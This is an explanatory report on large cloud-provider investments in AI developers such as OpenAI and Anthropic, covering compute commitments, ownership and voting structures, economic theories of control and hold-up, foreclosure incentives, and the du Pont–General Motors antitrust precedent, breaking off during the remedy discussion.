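# Large cloud investments in AI developers: historical precedents and the effects of unclear ownership on control

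## What cloud companies buy when they invest in an AI developer

Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the largest cloud providers, rent out computing power from their data centres. All three have also invested in the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2019. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, the maker of Claude, since 2023. More recently, Microsoft has also bought into Anthropic, and Amazon into OpenAI. By the end of 2026 the three had together invested close to $120 billion.

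These cloud companies are strategic investors, companies that buy into another for business reasons such as supply, technology or sales, as well as for financial return. They rent computing power to the developers they partly own, sell those developers' models to their own cloud customers for a fee, and sell competing models too. In the papers for its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic said its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

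### Why the supplier is also the investor

An AI developer needs computing power first to train a model and then to run it for users. Training means processing enormous amounts of text and other data while adjusting billions of numbers inside the model. Once the model is in use, every answer takes further computation. Both stages need large numbers of specialised chips working in parallel, connected by fast networks, as well as a lot of electricity and cooling.

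In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer-protection agency, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal documents about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes one unnamed provider as writing that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected models to cost $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

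Early sales do not cover such large computing bills. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it spent 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9 billion.

Raising money elsewhere, such as from pension funds, would not guarantee that a developer could rent the chips it needs. In 2023 some developers waited months for servers. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, which at the time of the FTC study outsiders could use only through those companies' clouds. Few other companies build on the scale of the large cloud companies. Amazon expects about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on its cloud business and generative AI, according to 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*.

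The provider gains a very large customer. FTC staff concluded from internal documents that several of the companies may have seen the investment and the cloud contract as linked. In those documents, one provider listed the cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. At least one provider, however, has said publicly that its investment and cloud contract were separate matters, negotiated by separate teams.

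### One deal, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 400 million shares worth $100 each. A cloud provider invests $10 billion and receives 100 million new shares, so it owns 20% of the new total of 500 million. This is a minority stake, meaning less than half. If someone later buys the whole developer for $100 billion, the provider receives $20 billion. The provider's rights to a share of profits or of the sale price are called cash-flow rights.

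On the same day, the developer signs a compute commitment, a promise to buy a minimum amount of computing power. Here the developer must buy at least $8 billion worth from the provider's cloud over five years, and it owes the full amount even if it needs only $6 billion worth.

So $8 billion of the $10 billion goes back to the provider as payment for its own computing, a pattern known as circular spending. The provider's 20% stake still costs it more than the remaining $2 billion, because it has to deliver that computing. If the chips, buildings and electricity cost $5 billion, its net outlay is $10 billion minus $8 billion plus $5 billion, or $7 billion. Meanwhile, it reports $8 billion of cloud revenue, all of which its own investment could have funded.

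The price of computing also matters, because a provider that offers a deep discount supplies more computing for the same $8 billion. FTC staff found that some discounts for partners were significantly larger than certain advertised discounts, but could not tell how they compared with those that other large customers negotiate privately.

One provider in the FTC study saw limited downside if the developer ran out of money, because it could resell the spare capacity or use it itself. That reasoning is sound if one developer fails while demand for AI stays high, but weaker if demand falls everywhere, since every provider would then have spare chips to sell.

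The provider also negotiates a revenue share, a contractual percentage of the developer's sales. With a 10% share, the developer would owe $500 million on sales of $5 billion, even in a year when it makes a loss and its shareholders get nothing.

Resale rights let the provider offer the developer's models on its own cloud platform and keep a fee. Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue through cloud providers' marketplaces in 2023, and Lichtenberg reports that the share reached about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Such contracts can also give the provider some control over when the developer releases its models, which an ordinary 20% shareholder doesn't have. FTC staff found that in at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.

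Finally, the provider learns how the models work, how the developer trains them, and what chips the developer will want next. In an FTC summary of the study, one provider calls this a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". According to another internal document, a partnership would teach the provider to refine such models sooner than if it waited for its own to mature. This knowledge is useful to a provider that sells rival models.

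| What the provider receives | Is it part of the 20%? | When it pays off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Yes | When the developer makes distributable profits, or when the provider sells |
| Compute commitment of $8 billion | No | As the provider delivers capacity, used or not |
| Revenue share of 10% | No | Whenever the developer makes a sale |
| Resale rights | No | Whenever a cloud customer buys the models |
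| Technical information | No | At once, even if the developer later fails |

The rows outside the 20% can be the larger part of what a cloud company buys. 陆 reports from Microsoft's filings that Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion into OpenAI by 30 June 2026, and that its commercial agreements with OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion of revenue in the preceding twelve months alone. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion in the next quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Microsoft has to pay for the data centres, so this revenue is not all profit, but anyone who looked only at the value of Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would miss it.

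### Votes, notes and board seats

An ownership percentage is also a poor guide to an investor's power. An ordinary share carries both cash-flow rights and voting rights, which let shareholders elect directors and approve major decisions such as a merger. A company can separate the two by issuing non-voting shares, which carry cash-flow rights but ordinarily no vote. If the provider's 100 million shares are non-voting, it owns 20% of the developer but has no votes.

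The provider might also put in part of its money as a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. If it spends $5 billion on shares and lends another $5 billion, convertible at $100 a share, it holds 50 million of the developer's 450 million shares, or 11.1%. Its as-converted stake, the percentage it would have if the loan had already become shares, is still 20%. Until the note converts, the provider is a lender for that half of the money. It ranks ahead of the shareholders if the developer fails, but the note ordinarily gives it no vote.

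Directors choose the chief executive and approve budgets and large transactions. An investor with a board seat can name a director, although that director owes duties to the company and not only to the investor. A board observer may attend meetings but not vote, which still lets the investor learn the company's plans early. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024.

Contracts also limit a developer. Exclusivity is a promise to use or supply only one partner for some purpose. OpenAI, for example, made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, though the two companies have since loosened those terms. No contract covers every future event, and the rights to decide whatever the contracts leave open are called residual control rights. In most companies, they belong to the board and ultimately to the voting shareholders.

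Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form does not determine who elects the directors.

### Three ways ownership can be unclear

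The parties often keep the terms private. As late as June 2026, Amazon had not published its percentage stake in Anthropic, which outsiders estimated to be in the mid-to-high teens (Fortune, 2026). Google's stake of roughly 14% was known from court documents. Anthropic's stock market listing made much of this information public, but not all of it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and several conversion prices were blacked out in the contracts Anthropic had to file.

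Comparing both sides' filings still leaves gaps. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, counted eighteen relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, only four of which both parties named. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes also differed by $15.7 billion. Valuing such notes requires judging what the shares will be worth, so careful accountants can disagree, but the difference is nearly as large as all the money Amazon has invested in Anthropic.

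Even when the figures are public, the size of a stake depends on which shares one counts. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% at the listing. If all of Amazon's notes became shares, its stake would rise to 23.6% and Google's would fall to about 12%. Counting the notes as shares therefore changes Amazon's stake from roughly equal to Google's to about twice as large.

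Control can also belong to someone other than the largest owner. Anthropic's co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits, while a separate trust can choose most of the board. Amazon and Google have no ordinary vote. Publishing every Anthropic contract in full would end the secrecy, but Amazon's ownership share would still differ from its voting share, and other people would still hold the votes.

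### How large the investments have become

FTC staff counted $24.3 billion in investments that the companies or the press had reported by January 2025. By the end of 2026 the total was nearly five times as large.

| Investor and developer | Reported by January 2025 | Latest figure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $13.75 billion | $11.9 billion paid, of $13 billion committed |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $8 billion | About $18 billion |
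| Google in Anthropic | $2.55 billion | About $33 billion |
| Amazon in OpenAI | None | $50 billion |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | None | At least $5 billion |
| Total | $24.3 billion | About $118 billion |

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appears to fall from $13.75 billion to $11.9 billion because the figures come from different sources, but Microsoft did not take money back. The first is a press figure that includes a share of a funding round in October 2024, and the second is what Microsoft reported having paid by June 2026. Google's total includes about $10 billion of shares from a private sale alongside Anthropic's listing, which Anthropic (2026) announced as complete on 20 November. Microsoft also bought shares in that sale, in addition to the $5 billion that Fortune reports it committed in late 2025, so its true figure is higher. More than half of the overall growth comes from Amazon's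 investment in OpenAI. Lee (2026) reported in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* that Amazon had finished paying its $50 billion for about 5% of OpenAI by early August.

The compute commitments have grown even faster. In January 2025, Anthropic's publicly known commitments were at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the new minimums at $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google. Anthropic must pay these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the providers deliver it.

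Anthropic's $276 billion commitment is roughly five times what the three providers have invested in it, whereas in the invented deal the commitment was smaller than the investment. "Circular spending" therefore describes only part of the present arrangements. Most of the money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors and lenders. The customers have made no matching promise, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that they can leave at any time.

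### Five questions for each case

Companies bought stakes in their customers and suppliers long before AI, in industries from cars to medicines. Comparing those deals with the present ones takes the same facts about each:

1. Who paid, and how much of the money came back as purchases?
2. Who supplied whom, and could the buyer have gone elsewhere?
3. Who voted, and who chose the directors?
4. What did the contracts require that the shares did not?
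5. How did it end: in a takeover, a court order, a bankruptcy, or with the two companies going their own ways?

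## How influence can be separated from ownership

A cloud provider with no voting rights in an AI developer can still decide how many chips the developer gets next year, because it owns the chips. Economists have studied this kind of power since the 1970s, mostly using examples such as printing presses and car bodies. Their models apply fairly well to AI.

### When the contract has no answer

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership by residual control rights, which let an asset's owner decide whatever the contracts about it leave open.

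In their simplest example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second printing would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover a second printing, so whoever owns the press decides whether to do one. The two will probably reach a deal, since both can profit from it, but a printer who can refuse will get a better price than one who can't.

A developer that rents its computers is in the publisher's position. Suppose it has rented 100,000 chips for five years, and in the second year a new model becomes so popular that it needs 50,000 more. If the contract gives it no option on extra chips, the provider decides whether to supply them, even if it owns no shares in the developer. The developer owns the model, so it can refuse if the provider wants to use the model in a way its licence doesn't cover, such as training a smaller model of the provider's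 own.

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) define ownership as a single right, to keep others from using an asset. Their example involves a chef, a skipper and a tycoon on a yacht. The chef can spend 100 on learning a new cuisine and then provide a service worth 240 to the tycoon, but the three can't agree on a price in advance. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon after training. An equal three-way split would give the chef 80, less than the training cost, so the chef doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so the chef and the tycoon split the 240 between themselves. The chef gets 120, which is enough to make the training worthwhile.

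Researchers who spend years on a model take a risk if they will need someone else's computers to run it, because the owner can demand better terms once the work is done. Hart and Moore conclude that two assets should have one owner if neither is any use without the other. A model and a data centre don't meet that condition, because the model is useless on its own but the provider can rent its chips to someone else. The developer can also move to another cloud if that cloud has room. The provider's power therefore depends on the market for chips. Under the same contract and with the same shares, a provider would have had more power during the server shortage of 2023 than in a glut.

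Grossman and Hart also explain why a provider might not want to buy the developer outright. A purchase would take the residual rights away from the people who run the developer, who would then have less reason to put effort into work whose results the new owner could redirect. The buyer also could not credibly promise to interfere only when it helps, because residual rights cover the decisions that nobody could list in advance. This problem is probably serious for an AI developer, since its best researchers can leave. A non-voting stake avoids much of it. As Hart and Moore point out, a company can get a share of another's profits by contract, and needs to own the other's assets only if it wants to control them.

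Economists have criticised this theory. In *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, Holmström (1999) argues that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) questions how parties could work out what the future will be worth to them yet be unable to describe it well enough to put it in a contract. Hart and Moore themselves note that they leave out risk and limits on wealth, and so can't say how to finance an investment. This is a large omission for AI, since developers sell shares to cloud companies partly because they can't pay for the computing themselves.

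### Hold-up

Power can also shift after the two sides sign a contract. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes what economists now call hold-up, in which one party makes an investment that is worth most with a particular partner, and the partner then demands better terms.

Their example is another printing press. The printer needs $5,500 a day to break even, of which $4,000 covers the cost of the press and $1,500 covers running it. A publisher agrees to pay the $5,500. Once the press is installed, moving it elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day. The publisher could then cut the price to just over $2,500, and the printer would still do better by accepting, because that covers the running costs and leaves slightly more than $1,000. If a second publisher would pay $3,500, the first can't go below that,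 so the most the printer can lose falls from $3,000 a day to $2,000.

A developer is vulnerable to hold-up once it has written its software for one provider's chips. Suppose it pays $100 million a month, and moving to an equally priced rival would add the equivalent of $30 million a month in rewritten code and delays. Its current provider could raise the price to nearly $130 million a month before switching made sense. A fixed-price contract prevents this until the contract expires or the developer needs more computing capacity than it ordered. Using several clouds, as Anthropic does, also helps.

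The provider runs the opposite risk. If it builds a data centre to suit one developer, that developer can threaten to leave unless the provider lowers its price. A compute commitment protects the provider against this.

Owning shares gives only weak protection against hold-up. If a provider that owns 13.4% of a developer charges it an extra $100 million, the provider bears about $13.4 million of the loss through its shares. It still gains $86.6 million, unless the higher price makes it lose future business.

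The best-known case of alleged hold-up involved a much larger stake. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies, and bought 60% of the company. According to Klein and colleagues, demand for closed bodies then rose sharply, the agreed pricing formula became very costly for General Motors, and Fisher refused to build plants next to its customer's factories. General Motors bought the remaining shares in 1926. Other economists, including Ronald Coase, later disputed much of this story, so it is weak evidence that hold-up caused the merger. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, emphasised that General Motors had acquired a working organisation as well as machines. Similarly, a company that bought an AI developer's computers and model might still lose the team.

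### Control that changes hands when money runs short

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, take up the financing problem that Hart and Moore set aside. An entrepreneur with no money needs an investor to fund a project. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also cares about something else, such as independence, reputation or a scientific aim.

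An entrepreneur and an investor can't agree in advance on what to do in every situation, so they agree on who will decide. Control should go to whichever of them usually makes the choices that produce the most value for the two together, though the entrepreneur should keep it only if the investor can still expect to recover the money. In intermediate cases, control can depend on an event that both can verify. With ordinary debt, for example, the borrower makes the decisions as long as it pays, and the lender gains power over the assets if it doesn't.

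An AI developer might want to delay a profitable model for three more months of safety testing. Its agreement with an investor could leave such decisions to the developer's board, but let the investor appoint most of the directors if the developer's cash falls below a year of computing bills. Control would then move to the investor without any change in shareholdings. A delay costs a developer most when it is short of cash, so the developer would lose the decision just when the disagreement mattered.

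Venture capital contracts, which finance young companies, often have such terms. In *Financial Contracting*, Hart (2001) discusses a study of these contracts by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that investors typically gain control if the company does badly, while founders keep or regain more of it if the company does well. In *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, Vauhkonen (2002) showed that Aghion and Bolton's main theoretical result on shifting control holds only under an additional condition.

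The investor in Aghion and Bolton's model also supplies only money. A cloud provider that could take control of a developer after a missed payment would have some influence over whether the payment was missed, because it also bills the developer for computing. Raising its prices or delivering computing capacity late might be enough to trigger the transfer of control.

### How a small owner keeps control

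*Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) examines three structures that let people control a company while owning a small part of it. The structures are shown here with invented percentages.

| Structure | How it works | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-class shares | Founders own 10% of the shares, with ten votes each; all other shares have one vote | 10% | 52.6% |
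| Pyramid | A family owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of B, which owns 51% of C | 13.3% of C | 51% of C, through A and B |
| Cross-ownership | Two companies own 30% of each other, and one person owns 21% of both and directs how each votes its shares in the other | 30% of the two together | 51% of each |

In all three structures, the controller bears little of the cost of a bad decision. Suppose a controller can gain $10 million personally from a deal that hurts the company, such as a purchase from a family business. A controller with half the cash-flow rights loses 50 cents for every dollar the company loses, so the deal stops being worthwhile for the controller once the company's loss passes $20 million. With 10% of the cash-flow rights, the limit is $100 million. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that these structures can be ten times as costly as control by someone who owns most of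 the cash-flow rights.

That claim is about what controllers could do. Courts restrain some of them, and so does the need to sell more shares later, since investors who expect abuse will pay less. The analysis also counts any loss to shareholders against the structure. But in a public benefit corporation, the controller may turn down profit to serve the stated purpose, which some shareholders accepted when they bought. The special share that Anthropic's co-founders hold can therefore protect the company's purpose, but it can also keep the founders' mistakes from being corrected.

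### What a stake does to an investor's own prices

Amazon and Google are in the opposite position, with large cash-flow rights in Anthropic and no ordinary vote. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, analyse how such a stake affects competition. They separate the investor's financial interest (its share of a rival's profits) from its control over what the rival does. Economists call a financial interest without control silent or passive.

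A company that raises its price loses some customers. If it owns part of a rival, it gets some of that money back, because some of those customers move to the rival. When the two companies charge the same price, the extra incentive to raise the price is:

*share of the rival's profits × share of lost customers who move to the rival × the rival's profit margin*

Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic at the November 2026 listing. Suppose both companies charge $100 and Anthropic keeps a 50% margin. If 20% of the customers Google loses move to Anthropic, Google gets back 0.134 × 0.20 × $50, or $1.34, through its stake for each customer it loses, which is about 1.3% of the price.

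Only the 13.4% is a reported figure. The equal prices, the 20% and the 50% are assumptions, and the result changes in proportion to each of them. For example, if 40% of lost customers moved to Anthropic, the result would be 2.7%. The stake has the same effect on Google's pricing as a $1.34 increase in the cost of serving each customer. Companies often pass on only part of a cost increase, so Google would not necessarily charge 1.3% more.

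Control greatly changes the calculation. If the investor could also set the rival's price, it would receive the full gain from every customer who switched from the rival to the investor, while bearing only 13.4% of the rival's loss.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Incentive to raise the price |
|---|---|---|
| Silent 13.4% stake | 0.134 × 0.20 × 0.50 | 1.3%, on the investor's own product |
| Full merger | 0.20 × 0.50 | 10%, on both products |
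| 13.4% stake with complete control | 0.20 × 0.50 ÷ 0.134 | 75%, on the rival's product |

The last two rows also assume that the investor earns a 50% margin and attracts 20% of the customers the rival loses. Control with a small stake can thus harm competition more than a full merger, because a full owner would bear all of the rival's losses. The 75% figure is an extreme case, because the rival's directors owe duties to the other shareholders, who would have good reason to sue.

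Most real stakes give the investor some influence but not complete control, and the formula can't show how much. Almost two decades later, O'Brien (2019) still described the link between ownership and control as unsettled in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*. Competition authorities use legal tests of influence instead of the formula. The formula also covers only prices, but a provider with a stake in a rival might respond by spending less on its own models.

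### When the investor also supplies the computers

Besides changing its own prices, a supplier can hurt a rival through foreclosure, which means refusing to sell the rival something it needs, charging more for it, or delivering it late. Foreclosure is profitable if the supplier gains more elsewhere than it loses in sales.

Suppose a provider rents computing to two competing developers, A and B, and owns 13.4% of A. Each developer earns $50 per customer after paying the provider $30 for computing. The provider makes $10 on that $30. It considers cutting off B and expects 40% of B's customers to move to A.

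For each customer B loses, the provider gives up $10. It earns back $4 by supplying more computing to A and another $2.68 (0.134 × 0.40 × $50) through its stake in A, so cutting off B would lose it $3.32 per customer. If the provider owned all of A, its share of A's extra profit would rise to $20, and cutting off B would gain it $14 per customer. The break-even stake in this example is 30%.

If chips are scarce, the result for the small stake reverses. The provider could rent B's unused chips to another customer at the same price, so it would lose nothing on computing and keep the $2.68 as a gain.

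Now suppose the provider also has its own model, on which it earns $50 per customer after all costs, and is considering cutting off A. If 20% of A's customers would move to the provider's model, the provider would gain an average of $10 for each customer A loses and give up $10 of profit on computing. It would break even if it had no stake in A, but with a 13.4% stake it would also lose $6.70 per customer, its share of A's profit.

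| Provider's choice | Chips plentiful | Chips scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off B, owning 13.4% of A | Loses $3.32 | Gains $2.68 |
| Cut off B, owning all of A | Gains $14 | Gains $20 |
| Cut off A to help its own model, with no stake in A | Breaks even | Gains $8 |
| Cut off A to help its own model, owning 13.4% of A | Loses $6.70 | Gains $1.30 |

All the figures except the 13.4% are invented. They suggest that a stake gives the provider a reason to favor the developer it partly owns and to treat that developer's competitors worse. These deals may therefore pose a greater risk to the competitors than to the developers that signed them.

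A provider has other reasons not to cut off a customer. It may owe damages under the contract, and its other cloud customers would notice. If B could quickly rent computers elsewhere, B would lose few customers, and the provider would lose B's business without gaining anything. The provider is more likely to slow B's access to the newest chips or reduce its discount than to refuse supply, and B would find that harder to prove.

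Foreclosure can also cut rivals off from customers. If a large developer promises to buy all its computing from one cloud provider, other providers lose the chance to sell to it. A cloud provider can also leave competing models out of the marketplace where its customers shop.

Economists have also studied the reverse case, in which customers hold stakes in their supplier, and the results depend on control. Hunold and Stahl (2016), in *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation*, found that stakes without control raise consumer prices. Brito, Cabral and Vasconcelos (2016), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Control in an Input Supplier*, found that consumers can gain if the customers have partial control, which they can use to push for cheaper inputs. Hart and Moore give the example of an oil pipeline that several refineries own together, each with a share linked to how much it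 uses the pipeline. In the AI deals, by contrast, the cloud company owns the shared equipment and holds shares in the AI developers that use it.

### What a stake can do for both sides

Supporters of strategic stakes claim three benefits. The first is that shares give the provider a reason to help the developer succeed, for example by lending it engineers or designing chips around its needs. But a provider with a 13.4% stake receives, through its shares, $13.4 million of every $100 million in value that it adds, so it may also need the extra cloud sales to make the effort worthwhile.

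Selling shares also spreads risk, because the developer owes no interest or repayment in a bad year and the investor bears part of any failure. A compute commitment requires the developer to pay even in a bad year, so a deal that combines the two can leave it with more fixed bills than before.

The strongest argument for these stakes is probably that they pay for investments nobody else would finance. A bank may not know whether a new chip will suit a particular developer, or what the equipment would be worth if the developer failed. The cloud provider knows more about both, and can reuse spare chips. An agreed price and a promised volume also make each side less afraid to invest first.

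Stakes between companies in related industries are common. Hunold and Stahl cite research which found that 53% of the large blocks of shares American companies held in other companies were in related industries. This is consistent with the claimed benefits, but companies would also buy such stakes if the stakes' only effect were to weaken competition.

Evidence from full ownership is more encouraging. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, reviewed studies of companies that owned their suppliers or distributors, and concluded that in most cases the arrangement was efficient for consumers as well as the companies. But those companies had usually bought the whole business, so they would bear the full financial loss if they harmed it. Alliances between drug companies and small biotechnology firms are a closer comparison to cloud investments in AI developers,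 because the larger partner often supplied the money and left the smaller one independent.

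## Du Pont and General Motors: a supplier that owned part of its customer

The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors (GM) at the end of the First World War, and for decades it was also GM's main supplier of paint. The US government sued in 1949. The courts ruled that a minority stake could break antitrust law even when the owner was a supplier and not a competitor. They then had to decide whether taking away du Pont's votes in GM would solve the problem.

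### How du Pont got its stake

Du Pont had made explosives for over a century by 1908, when the US Army and Navy decided to build their own plants. The company looked for other uses for nitrocellulose, the treated cotton in smokeless powder, and found them in lacquer, celluloid and artificial leather. The First World War then brought it $232 million in profits. Du Pont set aside $90 million for expansion and bought companies that made celluloid, rubber-coated fabric and paint, all of which carmakers needed.

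William Durant founded GM in 1908 by combining several car companies, but by 1915 he and a group of bankers were deadlocked over who should sit on its board. In *United States v. EI Du Pont De Nemours and Company*, the trial judge, La Buy (1954), describes the compromise. Each side named seven directors. Pierre du Pont, president of the du Pont company, named three neutral ones, including du Pont's treasurer, John Raskob, and became GM's chairman. Durant regained control in 1916 and urged the du Pont men to buy more shares.

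In December 1917 Raskob asked du Pont's finance committee for $25 million to buy a stake in General Motors. He expected du Pont to earn good profits, share control with Durant and take charge of GM's finances. He also wrote that the stake would "undoubtedly secure for us the entire Fabrikoid, Pyralin, paint and varnish business" of the car companies. Fabrikoid was du Pont's artificial leather and Pyralin its celluloid. He thought du Pont would in time "absolutely control and dominate" GM, with Durant's approval.

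By March 1918 du Pont owned roughly 23% of GM's common stock, and over the next two years its total spending rose to about $49 million. Time magazine later valued the stake at close to $2.7 billion.

### From shareholder to main supplier

Durant ran GM's operations while du Pont managed its finances. J. A. Haskell, a former du Pont sales manager, became the GM vice-president in charge of the operations committee. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1957), he tracked which GM divisions used du Pont's products and which used competitors', and he pushed the divisions to replace real leather with Fabrikoid. In early 1918 the president of Flint Varnish, GM's main paint supplier, asked Durant to buy him out because he had heard that du Pont owned GM shares and expected to lose GM as a customer. Du Pont bought his company.

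In 1921 Pierre du Pont, by then chairman of both companies, asked his brother Lammot whether GM was buying everything it could from du Pont. Lammot replied that four of GM's eight operating divisions bought all their paint and varnish from du Pont, five bought all their Fabrikoid, and seven bought all their celluloid.

Fisher Body, the maker of car bodies in the hold-up story, was the exception. The Fisher brothers still managed it, and for years they refused to switch to du Pont's products, even after GM became the sole owner. They had given way by the late 1940s. Du Pont therefore had more success with divisions whose managers were willing to cooperate than with a company that GM owned outright.

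### Why the Court ruled against du Pont

La Buy heard 52 witnesses over almost seven months and dismissed the government's case. In 1957 the Supreme Court reversed his decision by four votes to two, with three justices taking no part. Justice William Brennan wrote the opinion.

The Court decided the case under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law. Section 7 forbids a company to buy "the whole or any part" of another company's stock if doing so may reduce competition between the two, restrain commerce in some area, or tend to create a monopoly in "any line of commerce". Du Pont and GM had never competed, but the monopoly clause isn't worded to apply only to competitors, so Brennan held that it also covers a supplier that buys stock in its customer. The law sets no minimum size for the stake, so du Pont's 23% could be enough.

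The Court then had to decide how much of the market was at risk. GM's lawyers pointed out that du Pont's sales to GM made up only 3.5% of all sales of industrial finishes (paints, lacquers and varnishes) and 1.6% of sales of the relevant fabrics. Brennan counted only finishes and fabrics for cars. GM sold almost half of American cars, so he estimated that it bought about half of these materials. Du Pont supplied 68% of GM's finishes in 1947, so by his estimate its sales to GM alone made up about a third of the market for car finishes.

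Du Pont and GM also argued that the government was thirty years late, because Section 7 covers buying shares, not holding them. Brennan answered that Congress wanted to stop monopolies before they formed, and that a purchase can become a threat long after it is made. He therefore asked whether, at the time the government sued, there was a reasonable probability of harm. GM had made only about 11% of American cars in 1917. By 1947 it had 436,510 other shareholders, most with very small holdings, which made Du Pont's 23% block more powerful than before.

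Section 7 exempts a company that buys shares "solely for investment" and does not use them "by voting or otherwise" to reduce competition substantially. The U.S. Supreme Court found that du Pont met neither condition. Raskob had cited the paint and fabric business as a reason to buy in his report, and du Pont told its shareholders much the same in its annual reports for 1917 and 1918. La Buy had called the purchase "essentially an investment", and du Pont certainly wanted the profits, but the exemption requires investment to be the only purpose. Haskell's work inside GM then showed that du Pont used its position to win sales. Brennan added that even a company that buys shares purely as an investment loses the exemption if it later uses them to reduce competition.

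Justice Brennan accepted that the executives had acted honourably and that GM had paid attention to price and quality. But the government didn't need to prove that anyone had intended to create a monopoly, or that one had resulted.

### The argument that GM bought on merit

Justice Harold Burton dissented, joined by Felix Frankfurter. He thought Section 7 covered only purchases of competitors, since the government had never used it against a supplier. He also thought it unfair to judge a purchase by what happened decades later, because a company that bought shares lawfully could end up breaking the law merely because the other company grew.

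His most detailed evidence concerned paint. In the early 1920s varnishing a car took 12 to 33 days, and the finish lasted less than a year. In 1920 a du Pont employee invented a fast-drying lacquer, which the company sold as Duco. GM tested it against other manufacturers' finishes for two years before any division adopted it. By the end of 1925 every make of car except Ford and Cadillac used Duco, including makes in which du Pont had no stake. Cadillac, a GM division, adopted it later, and in 1927 Cadillac and Oldsmobile switched to a competitor's lacquer.

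Packard Electric, a cable maker, supports Burton's argument even more strongly. It bought most of its lacquer from du Pont as an independent company, but turned to du Pont's competitors after GM acquired it in 1932.

Burton also argued that if the shares had won du Pont its paint sales, they should have won it other sales too. In 1947 they had not:

| Product | GM's purchases from du Pont | Du Pont's share of GM's purchases |
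|---|---|---|
| Finishes | $18.7 million | 68.4% |
| Fabrics | $3.6 million | 38.5% |
| Solvents | $439,000 | 12.1% |
| Adhesives | $12,000 | 0.4% |
| Anodes, used in electroplating | $2,000 | 0.2% |

Brennan noted that in 1947 GM bought 83% of the Duco that du Pont made for cars, which looks like favouritism. Burton replied that by then Ford made most of its own paint, and that Chrysler had chosen a different supplier because it wanted to be that supplier's most important customer.

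Burton's argument is more convincing than Brennan's for the years after 1924, when Duco was clearly a good product. Merit is a weaker explanation for du Pont's sales just after it bought the shares, given Haskell's campaign and the fears of Flint's president. Even for those years the evidence is mixed, because du Pont supplied nearly all the coated fabric at Chevrolet and Oldsmobile before it owned any of GM. The record shows that du Pont asked for special treatment, but not how many of its sales depended on the shares. Brennan's test didn't require the government to show that, so the ruling could apply to many other suppliers with stakes in their customers.

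### Would it be enough to remove the votes?

The Supreme Court sent the case back to La Buy to choose a remedy. The government asked for divestiture, which would require du Pont to give up all of its roughly 63 million GM shares over ten years. Du Pont would distribute about two-thirds of them to its own shareholders as dividends. A trustee would sell the rest, which would otherwise have gone to two holding companies linked to the du Pont family.

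Du Pont offered to give up the votes on its GM stock but keep the shares and their dividends. Its own shareholders would vote the stock in proportion to their du Pont holdings.

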